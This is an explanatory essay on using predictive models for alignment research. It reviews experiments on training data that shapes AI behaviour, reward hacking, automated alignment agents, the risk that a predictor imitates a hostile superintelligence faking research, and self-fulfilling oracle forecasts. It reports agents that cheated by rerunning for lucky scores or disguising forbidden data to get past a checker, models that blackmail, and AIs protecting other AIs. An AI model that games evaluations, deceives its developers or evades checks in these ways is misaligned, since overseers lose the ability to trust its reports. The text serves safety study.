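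They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to its own. The invented documents covered the same situations as some of the questions. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

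| Training text | Questions matching the documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples clearly had an effect, including in situations the documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Random guessing would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance, and the extra bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions.

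The difference remained after further training that taught the models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. When Tice and colleagues also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary version. The invented documents lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. They also worked when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of the original training, so developers could use the method on a model they already had.

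These results fit the idea that a model told it is an AI predicts what an AI would do. But the models only had to choose the better of two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task, and they were far too weak to be tested on long tasks. The experiment also left out the reinforcement learning that leading laboratories now use to train models on tasks with checkable answers. After the further training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI was better aligned than the ordinary one, which is hard to explain by conditioning alone.

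Developers can also condition a model by labelling text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes earlier work in which developers made training depend on human preferences, or marked harmful text with a special token to steer what the model later wrote. A model can then learn what harmful text looks like without learning to imitate it. In a similar method, developers label each output with its reward and then ask the model for output with a particular reward. Hubinger and colleagues like the control this gives but warn that a careless user could ask for a far higher reward than any in the model's training data.

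Anthropic has trained Claude models on fictional stories about admirable AI and on documents about its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Its paper *Teaching Claude why* reports that these texts improved alignment even though they looked nothing like the tests. Together they cut the rate of behaviour such as blackmail by more than a factor of three. Training on situations very similar to the test also reduced blackmail, but didn't improve the results of a broader assessment.

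The largest improvement came from training Claude on a small set of conversations in which it advised people about ethical dilemmas. Anthropic reports in a technical post that this reduced the rate to zero. The test required Claude to act by itself with software tools, so it wasn't just repeating what it had practised. But this training was less like conditioning, because the conversations demonstrated how to reason about a problem rather than providing evidence about how AI systems usually behave.

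Training documents seem less reliable when later training works against them. Models that learn to reward hack (get a high score without doing the task properly) sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this by adding documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The models then spoke well of reward hacking, but they still became broadly misaligned once they learned to do it. Telling models during the later training itself that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the misalignment.

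Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can steer a model predictably when they add a new association, but have unpredictable effects when they are meant to override an existing one. Tice and colleagues found that their documents did not stop narrow bad training from causing general misbehaviour. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which reviews related experiments, calls the evidence mixed on how well such effects survive later training. This is a serious weakness for a pivotal use, because a model could express all the right beliefs and still learn the wrong lesson from its next round of training.

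### Predicted researchers and automated ones

Anthropic has begun to automate safety research with agents. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked whether language models, which were already speeding up the development of their successors, could also speed up alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model to supervise it, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

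A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults, including deception, flattery and power-seeking, in small models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one GPU and checked the score.

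For all ten faults, the agents found a method that also improved the score on a test they had never seen, and their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, but never by enough to fail the experiment's rather loose check on general ability.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea for each fault. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

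Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result does show that agents can produce useful safety research cheaply when a computer can score it. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers.

They also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it raised the stronger model's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% the released version reached after Anthropic's full alignment training. This resembles the plan of using each generation of AI to help align the next, although the same kind of automated audit both guided the work and measured the result.

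Unlike the predictors that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, these agents choose methods because of the scores that follow. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of the offenders ran the same method again in the hope of a lucky score, but some tried to disguise forbidden training data to get it past the program that checked their work. A faithful prediction of a conscientious researcher would contain no such tricks, because she wouldn't have used them.

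The agents do run real experiments, which gives them one large advantage over a predictor. A predictor asked for next year's research paper has to estimate the experimental results. If it can't reliably predict whether a method works, it can still write a convincing account of success when nobody has discovered anything. Its users would have to run the important experiments themselves. Predicted research, like the work of emulated researchers, should therefore be most valuable on questions that people can settle by thinking.

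Automated agents are also hardest to supervise on those thinking questions. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and warn that an agent more eager for reward might manipulate the evaluation. *Can we safely automate alignment research* identifies the main obstacles as bad evaluation and scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers. It suggests using agents on experimental work first, partly to develop better ways of checking research that nobody can score. A predictor would need those checks too, since its users can ask for an honest expert's work but can't confirm from the text alone that they got it.

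## When would the predictor imitate a hostile AI instead of well-meaning people?

A predictor continues a text as its most probable author would have, and that author could be an AI. The more impressive the work users ask for, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it, and that AI might be hostile to its readers. Hubinger and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal.

Suppose, for example, that users condition a predictor on an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, the best explanation for such a game would have been two exceptional human players. By 2022, a strong enough game would almost certainly have come from a machine, so a good predictor would continue it with a machine's moves.

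They saw something similar in GPT-3.5. Given the title "The future of AI", the model wrote a bland article about jobs and progress, then added that an AI writer had written it. When they asked for the author straight after the title, it gave the name "Sophia". The model may have detected that the article's style was a machine's, or such a line may be more common at the end of AI-written articles. OpenAI had also trained this model further on human feedback, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

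Mathematics has since become more like chess. Now that OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts, a predictor trained on recent text could reasonably predict that an AI wrote the proof of a famous conjecture. The same may happen in alignment research, since Anthropic's agents have already beaten experienced researchers' ideas on problems that a computer can score. The growing amount of AI-written text online makes this worse by raising the chance that an AI wrote any given document, even an ordinary one.

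An AI author isn't necessarily dangerous; a chess program, for example, only plays chess. The objection also assumes that some of the possible authors are malign superintelligences, which would write false alignment research to get people who trusted it to build the wrong thing.

In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), Lucassen and colleagues suggest why an AI that had already taken over its own world might still fake research. The AI might suspect that it exists only in a prediction, or that there are other worlds where people will ask predictors for research. Faking a thousand years of research would take it little effort and might give it influence in a world it could not otherwise reach. This motive is speculative, but the predictor only has to consider it possible.

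The predictor could be dangerous when imitating a malign superintelligence even if it isn't superintelligent itself and has never seen text by one. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher doing his best to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should follow his advice, even though he is only human, and they think hundreds of such people could endanger humanity. An early predictor might imitate a hostile AI so clumsily that its users noticed the danger, but Hubinger and colleagues consider it very risky to provoke this deliberately.

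### How an unlikely request raises the risk

Let *m* be the probability, according to the predictor, that a malign superintelligence already exists and can fake any observation. Let *q* be the probability that people would produce the requested result if no such system existed. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the result comes from the malign system:

risk = *m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)*q*)

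Suppose *m* is 1 in 1,000. Out of a million possible worlds, 1,000 contain the malign system, and all of those show the requested result because the system fakes it. If people have a 1 in 100 chance of producing the result themselves, it also appears in 9,990 of the other worlds, so about 9% of the worlds that show the result are malign. If people have only a 1 in 10,000 chance, the result appears in about 100 of the other worlds, and the malign share rises to 91%.

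| Chance that people would produce the result | Chance that the prediction comes from the malign system |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, and nobody knows what a real predictor's figure would be. But the table shows why a complete solution to alignment, published next year, would be so dangerous to ask for. Honest researchers are very unlikely to produce one by then. A hidden superintelligence is also very unlikely, but it may be the more likely explanation for such a solution.

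Asking the predictor about a distant date adds another danger. Jermyn, one of Hubinger's co-authors, points out in *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022) that somebody may build a deceptive AI before that date. A request for what researchers will be writing in 50 years contains no suspicious condition, but it has a decent chance of returning such an AI's work.

### The floor

Since *q* can't be more than 1, neither can the denominator, so the risk can't fall below *m*. Users can get close to this floor by asking for something that would almost certainly have happened anyway, but they will learn little from the answer. Conditions on future events can make it less likely that anyone builds a new malign system, but they can't remove one that already exists and is faking the evidence.

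Hubinger and colleagues think the floor could be quite high by the time anyone has such a powerful predictor, if only because the predictor would be uncertain about what other laboratories had built. It also depends on the probabilities the predictor assigns, rather than the users' estimates. Users might treat a nuclear war as a safe condition because they consider it fairly likely, while the predictor, with a better model of international politics, gives it almost no chance. Users could ask for the probability of a future event before conditioning on it, but getting one for an alternative version of the present would be much harder.

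The floor also depends on the malign system being able to foresee and fake whatever users will ask for. If it can do this only with probability *g*, the condition multiplies the odds of a malign author by *g*/*q*, which reduces the risk when *g* is less than *q*. A commenter on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* therefore suggested preparing ten equally useful conditions and choosing one at random, so that the AI would have at most a one in ten chance of guessing which one was chosen.

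The reply was that choosing the condition at random gains nothing over using a vaguer one. Suppose there are four useful events, of which at most one can happen, each with a natural probability of 1 in 8. If users pick one at random, the AI guesses right 1 time in 4, so the odds of a malign author double. If they instead condition on any one of the four having happened, the natural probability is 1 in 2 and the AI can make sure of it, so the odds also double. Both commenters concluded that users should choose the least specific condition that serves their purpose, though one wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on random choice.

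There may be a similar floor because a predictor could come to believe that its training data come from a simulation, run by a future AI that can change what the cameras show whenever it likes. Conditioning on very unlikely events would strengthen this belief, because such events are easier to arrange in a simulation. No observation can rule the simulation out, since anything people might observe could also appear in it. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that conditioning can solve this problem. They want a predictor that considers only the physical process that really collected its data, and they think people would probably need to inspect its inner workings to be confident they had one.

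### Worlds where AI has stalled

The simplest remedy is to describe a world in which nobody could have built a powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, or a steep rise in the price of computing. Jermyn proposes a milder event, an American ban on exporting AI chip designs. Most of these chips are designed in the United States and made abroad, so the ban would set production back a few years while companies built factories at home. Given America's history of protectionism, the ban wouldn't look like the work of a hidden AI.

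This can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose the predictor gives a 30% chance that somebody will build a malign superintelligence within ten years, and a chip shortage with a 1 in 20 chance of happening would cut this to 5%. With *m* still at 1 in 1,000, conditioning on the shortage makes it about 2% likely that a malign system already exists and faked the shortage. The total risk is then about 7% instead of 30%. However, the users must also condition on the research they want, and every unlikely discovery they add to the request raises the risk again.

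Jermyn would use the years gained to arrange a longer delay. In the predicted world, a religion might spread that sees dignity only in the products of human work, so people lose interest in AI and explore space instead. The years have to be gained first, because a sudden change in human values would look like manipulation if a powerful AI could already exist. He suggests starting with very mild conditions and exploring perhaps one month at a time.

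People in these worlds would also have no powerful AI to experiment on, so they would have to solve alignment mostly by theory.

### Predicting the past

Training a predictor only on old text is the only remedy that lowers the floor. If its data stop before anyone could have built a superintelligence, the predictor should give a much smaller probability to one already existing. If *m* falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the risk from a result that people had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing falls from about 91% to about 1%.

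Training only on text from before a cut-off date makes the predictor less capable. Jermyn thinks a cut-off before the internet would probably leave too little text to train on. A later cut-off leaves more text but raises the minimum risk that the predictor imitates a hostile AI, and if users ask only about the time between the cut-off and the present, they can't get very long research programmes from it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest finding out whether developers could assemble a dataset now that is large enough to keep using for future models.

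Developers could instead train the predictor on everything and ask about a past that never happened, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. Because the training data would show that there was no such war, the predictor might treat the request as fiction, or as evidence that a superintelligence had tampered with history. Its predictions might also stay too close to real history. Jermyn imagines a condition that should prevent the industrial revolution, but the predicted world still develops aeroplanes because the training data are full of them.

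Even a predictor with no recent data can infer from its own existence that somebody later built it. It might take that as fixed and predict a history that leads to its creation, although users wanted it to predict a world without powerful AI. An early data cut-off also doesn't lower the probability it assigns to all its data coming from a simulation.

### Worlds where AI is aligned

Conditioning the predictor on a world where every major laboratory has adopted a safe method would make any AI author it imitates less dangerous, but Hubinger and colleagues don't think anyone yet knows which method to specify for powerful agents.

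The condition also has a price of its own. If the predictor gives a 1 in 50 chance that the laboratories would cooperate so well, then with *m* at 1 in 1,000 the risk is already about 5% before anyone has asked for any research. (Friendly superintelligences might try to reach readers in other worlds too. Lucassen and colleagues list this as an open question and don't rely on it.)

### Many short runs

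Splitting the work into smaller requests reduces the risk of a malign answer. Suppose a solution needs two independent discoveries, each with a 1 in 100 chance of appearing naturally. The chance of both appearing naturally is 1 in 10,000, and if users ask for both at once, the risk that the answer is malign is 91%. If they ask for each discovery separately, the risk is 9% each time, and the chance that at least one answer is malign is about 17%.

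Jermyn would run many predictions of the next five years of alignment research. In some, users would condition on researchers paying more attention to a particular part of the problem. In others, users would ask what the researchers wished they had done with the five years, which could reveal a dead end before anyone in the real world pursued it.

However, small risks accumulate. If each run has an independent 1% chance of producing a malign output, the chance of at least one in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If one is enough to cause a catastrophe, even a 1% risk per run makes many runs too dangerous.

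The risks of separate runs may not be independent. If the predictor is certain whether a malign AI exists, and only its users are unsure, then either all the runs are safe or all of them are malign, and 100 runs are no more dangerous than one. But Lucassen and colleagues point out that a malign AI could hide its traces from the internet. This wouldn't change the average probability that the predictor assigns to such an AI existing, but it would make the predictor less certain either way. The runs would then differ more, and doing many of them would add more risk.

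Users could also ask three runs the same question and take the majority answer. If each run has an independent 1% chance of being malign, the chance that malign answers win is 0.03%. Voting works well for a choice between a few options, but it is hard to apply to research papers. It also assumes that an outvoted malign run does no harm, whereas Hubinger and colleagues warn that the predictor might imitate an AI that tries to hack the computers it runs on.

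Short runs are least useful when each idea depends on the one before. If the predictor is told that five years of predicted research exists today and is asked for the next five, Jermyn thinks it will almost certainly infer a powerful AI, because five years of work will have appeared overnight. Parallel runs can therefore supply many researcher-years, but not the long, continuous thinking that made the 50 emulated researchers so valuable.

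### Removing AI-written text

If developers removed every AI-written document from the training data, the predictor might learn that its data never include such documents, no matter how much people write about AI. It would then keep predicting human authors, even in a future with many AIs. Developers could still use recent text, which an early cut-off date would exclude, as long as they knew that people had written it.

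The filter would have to be extremely good, because a single AI-written document in the filtered data would contradict the rule that there are none. This standard is hard to meet when many people edit AI drafts. Nobody knows how to control exactly what rule a model learns from filtered data, either. Hubinger and colleagues think the most serious objection may be that a malign superintelligence could manipulate people into writing what it wanted, in which case humans really would have written the text.

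Lucassen and colleagues consider removing a different kind of text, the kind that makes a manipulative AI seem likely. The experiment on small models described earlier gives this some support, since filtering out most discussion of AI made the models choose misaligned actions less often. But that experiment tested models that were told they were AI assistants, and filtering might have a different effect on a predictor's guess about who wrote a research paper. Knowing less about AI would also make the predictor worse at predicting alignment research, which is what its users want it to do.

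### Asking for less

The remaining option is to request only what people could plausibly produce. This makes sense even with a weak predictor, because an ambitious request makes the predictor more likely to infer an AI author, whether or not it can produce what was requested. Hubinger and colleagues would list conditions from most to least likely, try them in order, and stop once the answers no longer improved. Going further down the list would add risk without benefit.

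Lucassen and colleagues say users should never impose a condition whose probability is below the prior odds of a malign AI multiplied by the odds of success by other means. If *m* is 1 in 1,000 and the best alternative has a 20% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 4, this limit is about 1 in 4,000. At that point the prediction has an 80% chance of being malign, so it is as likely to fail as the alternative. They recommend staying far above the limit, because relying on it would require extraordinary confidence in the estimates.

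Users would also have to be careful about how they acted on the answers. If a laboratory takes strange actions on a predictor's advice, the real world starts to look as if a hidden AI were directing it, and later predictors are then more likely to imitate a hostile AI when given an unlikely condition. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer a few reasonable-looking actions with broad effects to a long series of strange ones.

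A modest request would be for research on how to condition predictors safely. People are more likely to make progress on that than to solve alignment as a whole, so a human author is more plausible. But the predicted researchers might conclude that no safe way exists. A careful laboratory that had used its lead over its rivals to build the predictor would then have wasted that lead.

### Does it work only in a world that was already safe?

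Hubinger and colleagues therefore conclude that "we're only safe if we were already going to be safe". People can safely ask a predictor about the future if malign AI is unlikely to arise, but then they have much less need of the answer. When malign AI is likely, they need help badly, but the predicted future is full of the systems they fear. Unless one of the remedies makes predictors safe to use even then, predictors do nothing to reduce the overall danger.

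Lucassen and colleagues offer a way to see how much the remedies could achieve. Suppose a plan has probability *c* of working if people simply carry it out. They could instead condition a predictor on the plan having worked and copy the resulting research. If an honest prediction always leads to success, their chance is

(1 − *m*)*c* / ((1 − *m*)*c* + *m*)

If *m* is 1 in 1,000, a plan with a 1% chance of working in reality gives a 91% chance of success when people predict its results instead, because the plan only has to succeed in the predicted world.

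The advantage shrinks as *m* grows. When *m* is 40%, prediction beats carrying out the plan only if the plan has less than a one in three chance of working, and when *m* is 50% or more, it never does. The method could therefore help a world that is heading for disaster, as long as the predictor is fairly sure the disaster hasn't already begun, so requiring the world to be "already safe" is too strict.

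That leaves a period when predictors are useful and *m* is still low. In 2022 Lucassen and colleagues thought that *m* was probably low enough, unless developers had to use training data recent enough to push *m* above 50%. Recent text contains more evidence that could raise *m*. For example, the attack on Hugging Face is public evidence that AI agents can cooperate secretly against people's wishes, though not of a superintelligence.

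The 91% is also far too optimistic as a forecast, because it assumes that the predictor is accurate, has no aims of its own and knows enough to write research that nobody has done yet. The calculation only compares the danger of a malign author with the danger of doing without the predictor.

### The ceiling, and what a pivotal act needs

If no human society could produce a result, *q* is zero and the formula gives a risk of 100%. Removing AI from the predicted world can't help, because only an AI could produce the result. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this limits their whole approach. They put the ceiling at what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years.

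Melting every GPU and emulating 50 researchers both seem to lie above that level, at least if the work has to be done within a few years, so a predictor asked for the designs would probably imitate an AI author. The predictor also returns only text. Lucassen and colleagues note that if the predicted world was saved because its governments worked together, readers can copy the research but not the political victory. Instructions for the policy might be useful, but readers would still have to persuade their own governments.

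The best reply is that a pivotal act may not need superhuman ability if people could solve alignment themselves given enough time. Hubinger and colleagues hope that the first AI systems able to transform the world will still be below the ceiling, and that predicted human research will be enough to align the stronger systems that follow.

Lucassen and colleagues give an example of how much saving time could matter. In it, alignment takes 35 years on average and AGI arrives in 25, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. If the two dates are independent, alignment comes first only about 8% of the time. Saving five years raises this to 24%, and saving ten raises it to 50%. Even with a 9% risk of a malign prediction, the chance after saving ten years would be about 45%, more than five times the original 8%. So the method could be well worth its risks even if it only produced work that people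 could have written.

Five years of research may not be enough, however. Yudkowsky's imaginary textbook comes from a hundred years in the future, after many failed attempts. A human society could presumably write it, so it is below the ceiling in principle, but the predictor's prediction would have to span a century in which nobody built a malign AI.

Jermyn had earlier proposed going much further, in a scenario he called "Patient Research". The predicted world strictly bans machine learning, and its researchers spend thousands of years on an alignment scheme that a computer can verify. That should be long enough if people can solve the problem at all. But he concedes that this requires a perfect predictor, which nobody will have. A world that keeps such a ban for thousands of years is also very unlikely, so the floor is a problem for this request too.

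A commenter doubted that a predictor able to predict a thousand years would arrive before an AI that could destroy the world. Jermyn wasn't sure either. He thought predictors were well ahead of other kinds of AI in general ability, and that longer predictions might mostly require more computing power. A clever predictor could take shortcuts, so predicting twice as many years would take less than twice the computing power.

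The time needed depends on what kind of problem alignment is. If researchers can divide it into many separate questions, parallel runs of a few years each might cover most of it at a tolerable risk. If it takes a long series of ideas, each building on the last, users would need a predicted world that stays free of powerful AI for decades or centuries, and they would have to make that world seem likely enough for the predictor to imitate people instead of a hostile AI.

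## Would the predictor remain free of goals of its own?

A predictor that imitates a hostile AI may have no goals itself, because it is only writing what it expects such an AI to write. But the case for using predictors also assumes that a predictor doesn't choose its answers to get something it wants, and this could be false. People react to predictions, so a predictor might learn to favour the ones that make the world easier to predict. It might also become a planner itself in order to predict people who make plans. Even a predictor with no goals might form an agent together with the people who follow its advice.

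### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose two laboratories are negotiating a pause in AI development, and both ask an oracle they trust how likely the talks are to break down. If the forecast is 50%, they carry on, and the talks break down half the time. If the forecast is 99%, each laboratory assumes that the other is about to leave and hurries back to work, so the talks break down 99% of the time. The second forecast is a self-fulfilling prediction, one that comes true because people learn of it and react. Both forecasts are accurate once people have read them, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle should give.

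The usual ways of scoring forecasts do favour one of them. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts get lower scores. The average scores here are:

- for the 50% forecast, ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, whatever happens
- for the 99% forecast, 0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.01 ≈ −0.06

An oracle optimizing for a high score will therefore forecast 99% and wreck the talks. If the talks had a 50% chance of breaking down whatever the oracle said, a forecast of 99% would score about −2.3 on average, so unjustified confidence normally lowers the score. But the forecast scores well if making it causes the breakdown to become that likely. If a forecast of 1% would also make itself accurate, it would score exactly as well as 99%, because the score depends on how certain the outcome is and not on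 whether it is good or bad.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, describes an extreme version of this worry. Life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everybody is dead or under the control of a malign superintelligence. A single forecast would rarely give an oracle enough influence to bring about such a world, but an oracle that every major government consulted daily would have much more influence.

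Developers would train an oracle on past events, which its own predictions never affected. An oracle that takes the effects of its predictions into account would therefore score as well in training as one that ignores them. The two would start to differ only when people began to read their answers. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores these effects. It treats the rest of the world as fixed, and under that assumption only one forecast is correct. They consider such an oracle ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train for it.

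They are more hopeful about myopia, meaning that an oracle tries to make each prediction accurate without considering its effect on later ones. Training on past data gives some reason to expect this. A model that gave a worse answer now to make later questions easier would lose points and gain nothing, because its answers can't change questions that developers have already written. Myopia would rule out a long campaign to make the world simpler, but not the 99% forecast, which improves its own score.

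### Answers that nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. In Stuart Armstrong's original proposal, the operators pick a small share of questions at random, hide the oracle's answers to them until the events are over, and train the oracle only on those cases. Because it is scored only when nobody has read its answer, it learns to answer every question as if nobody will. If the talks would break down half the time without a forecast, the correct answer is 50%, and frightening the negotiators would not raise the oracle's score.

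Training the oracle only on hidden answers is slow and expensive. If the operators hide one answer in 100, they need to ask 10,000 questions to get 100 training examples. They also have to do without the hidden answers, some of which they will badly want. Rubi and Johannes expect the operators to ask the same question again in different words. If they act on the second answer, the oracle will have influenced the outcome they use to score the hidden one.

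A second oracle causes a similar problem. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about the price of computer chips. OpenAI's oracle predicts the price in a world where nobody reads its own answer but people do read the answer from DeepMind's oracle, and DeepMind's oracle does the reverse. Each forecast then depends on the other, and the only stable result is a pair of forecasts that come true once people have read them. Two oracles may therefore bring back the self-fulfilling predictions that hiding the answers was supposed to remove.

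If the operators ask about a world in which the oracle doesn't exist, people in that world would still want an answer and might build another oracle to get it. To prevent this, the operators would have to ask about a world where nobody can build any oracle, and a developer can't train an oracle to predict such a world by occasionally hiding its answers. That world would also differ greatly from the real one. Rubi and Johannes think it might still produce useful alignment research but not good policies for delaying AGI. Research is the use of a predictor that comes closest to being pivotal, so this restriction may matter less than it seems to.

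How the oracle represents the imaginary world also matters. A person asked whether Superman would beat Harry Potter knows the fight is fictional, but may still choose an answer that impresses his friends. Similarly, an oracle could answer a question about a world without oracles while knowing that real people will read its answer. An oracle that didn't know it existed would be safer, but it could work out a great deal just from knowing that machines make predictions.

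Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that counterfactual questions describe the wrong world, because anyone who asks how likely something is "assuming I never learn this answer" is about to learn it. The objection is weaker for some purposes. A town can ask how many people a flood will kill if nobody gets a warning, then use the answer to decide whether to issue one. But the laboratories wanted to know how their talks would go, and the talks will go differently once both sides have read a forecast.

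Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers influence people, since that is why people ask. He wants to stop the oracle from choosing among several answers that would each come true. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the reply. A forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would come true if the oracle announced it. Heitzig's oracle instead reports a set of probabilities built by a fixed rule. It starts with the chance of success if it declines to answer, then adds the chance that would result from announcing that number. It keeps adding the chances that would result from announcing any selection of the numbers it has so far, until no new ones appear.

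In the talks example, the set contains only 50%, because that is the chance without a forecast and announcing it changes nothing. For the founder, whose chance without a forecast is 40%, Heitzig's rule gives a vaguer answer of 10% to about 26%, plus some scattered values up to 40%. The set excludes 80% and 90%, even though either would come true if the oracle announced it. Another version of the rule includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but its answer runs from 10% to 90%, which gives her very little information. Both rules would stop the oracle from steering people by its choice of answer, but they don't ensure that the answer has good effects, and Heitzig hasn't tested them on a trained model.

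### Predicting people who plan

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* describes an agent as repeating five steps. The agent observes the world, models it, forecasts the effects of possible actions, chooses an action by how much it values those effects, and acts. A "nonagent" leaves out or changes at least one step. Ngo's planner would be one example, since it would write plans without considering how to get people to follow them.

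A predictor of human writing looks for the text that a person would probably write, whatever its effects, whereas an agent forecasts effects and chooses between them. But some of the people the predictor imitates are planners. To predict what a good general will order, it has to work out which orders would win the battle. Arbital warns that an imitator might have to reproduce this kind of reasoning internally, in which case "the implied dangers end up pretty much the same".

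Arbital presents this failure only as a possibility. Being able to plan is different from using plans to choose one's own answers. A program that predicts chess moves has to find strong moves when it predicts a grandmaster, but it should predict a blunder when the player is a beginner. A program whose goal was to win would not play that blunder. So the predictor can plan toward whatever aim each person has, without acquiring an aim that stays the same across people.

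The difference between predicting agents and being one could still disappear. In the comments on the online summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a reader suggested that knowledge about agents might "jump the gap". A model that has learned to predict deceptive agents might recognize that its own situation is similar to theirs and start to deceive. It would already have the necessary skills, so a small change in how it used them could be enough. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that this has happened, or a reason why it couldn't.

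Ordinary imitation may copy human motives as well as human skills. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests this as an explanation for misbehaviour that doesn't help an AI with its user's task, such as breaking safety rules to protect another AI. Human text contains many examples of people protecting their friends. If this explanation is right, a model can act on a motive that no developer rewarded, merely because people in its training data would have had it.

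Arbital also describes the opposite failure. An AI that only estimates probabilities may be unable to manage its own thinking, because deciding what to think about next is a choice made for its effects. Such an AI would be "safe but useless, much like a rock". To rule out both failures, somebody would have to know which mental abilities a particular pivotal act needs and which of them can be separated from agency. Arbital says people usually skip this work and just propose an AI that answers questions.

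### Does following an oracle's advice create an agent?

Another reader of the summary argued that if people act in any way on an AI's advice, "then it's an agent". On this view, it makes no difference whether the AI acts directly or persuades people to act for it. A second commenter replied that agency depends on how developers create a system rather than on what people do with its outputs.

The second commenter points out that a powerful agent is worrying because it selects its outputs to cause certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent them. Its outputs therefore have to change when people's likely reactions change. An oracle that works as intended selects its answers by a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on those reactions.

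Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge can carry a 20-tonne lorry. An oracle that reports the truth gives the same answer whether she plans to open the bridge or demolish it. An agent that wanted the bridge gone would base its advice on how she was likely to respond, and would reverse it if it knew she always did the opposite. Choosing answers for their effects is what makes agents dangerous, and the oracle doesn't start doing so because the engineer uses its honest answer. The commenter set aside self-fulfilling predictions, where the truth depends on how people react.

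However, the oracle and its users together can still be an agent. Someone could ask the oracle which action would best achieve a goal, carry it out, report what happened and ask again. Arbital's five steps would then all happen, some inside the machine and some outside it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* itself warns that bad actors could turn a non-agentic AI into an agent in this way. One commenter thought this might even happen by accident whenever an oracle's outputs have a consistent route to the world, for example if people ask it what code to put in a robot and install whatever it writes.

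If the answers are honest, the goal of this larger agent comes from the person asking the questions. That removes the danger of a hidden goal in the oracle, but people could still pursue a bad goal or misjudge a powerful plan. An operator attempting a pivotal act would be building such an agent with a very ambitious goal, so a predictor that stayed free of goals would solve only part of the operator's problem.

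### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, hopes to build a predictor that avoids most of these problems from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" in which one part invents theories to explain observations and another uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. It could help human scientists, check the actions of less trustworthy agents, and assist with research on how to build smarter systems safely.

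Bengio now leads this work at LawZero, a non-profit. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal safety argument for the design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It relies on changes to both the data and the training.

Developers would first mark each statement in the training data by its source, writing it as a plain fact only if it came from a direct measurement, a computation or a proof. They would turn every other statement into a record that somebody said it. For example, the predictor would read that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. During training, it would have to estimate whether the claim was true, because its truth is one possible explanation of why the society made it.

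If this works, it would remove a serious limit on the predictors that Hubinger and colleagues describe. Users of those predictors can specify that a camera shows a diamond, but not that the diamond is really there. A user of Scientist AI could ask about the diamond itself, in the form reserved for facts, and get the predictor's own estimate instead of what a person would say. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claimed that a confident answer from such a system would deserve trust, because the system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it believes.) The later paper is more cautious and grants that the predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words.

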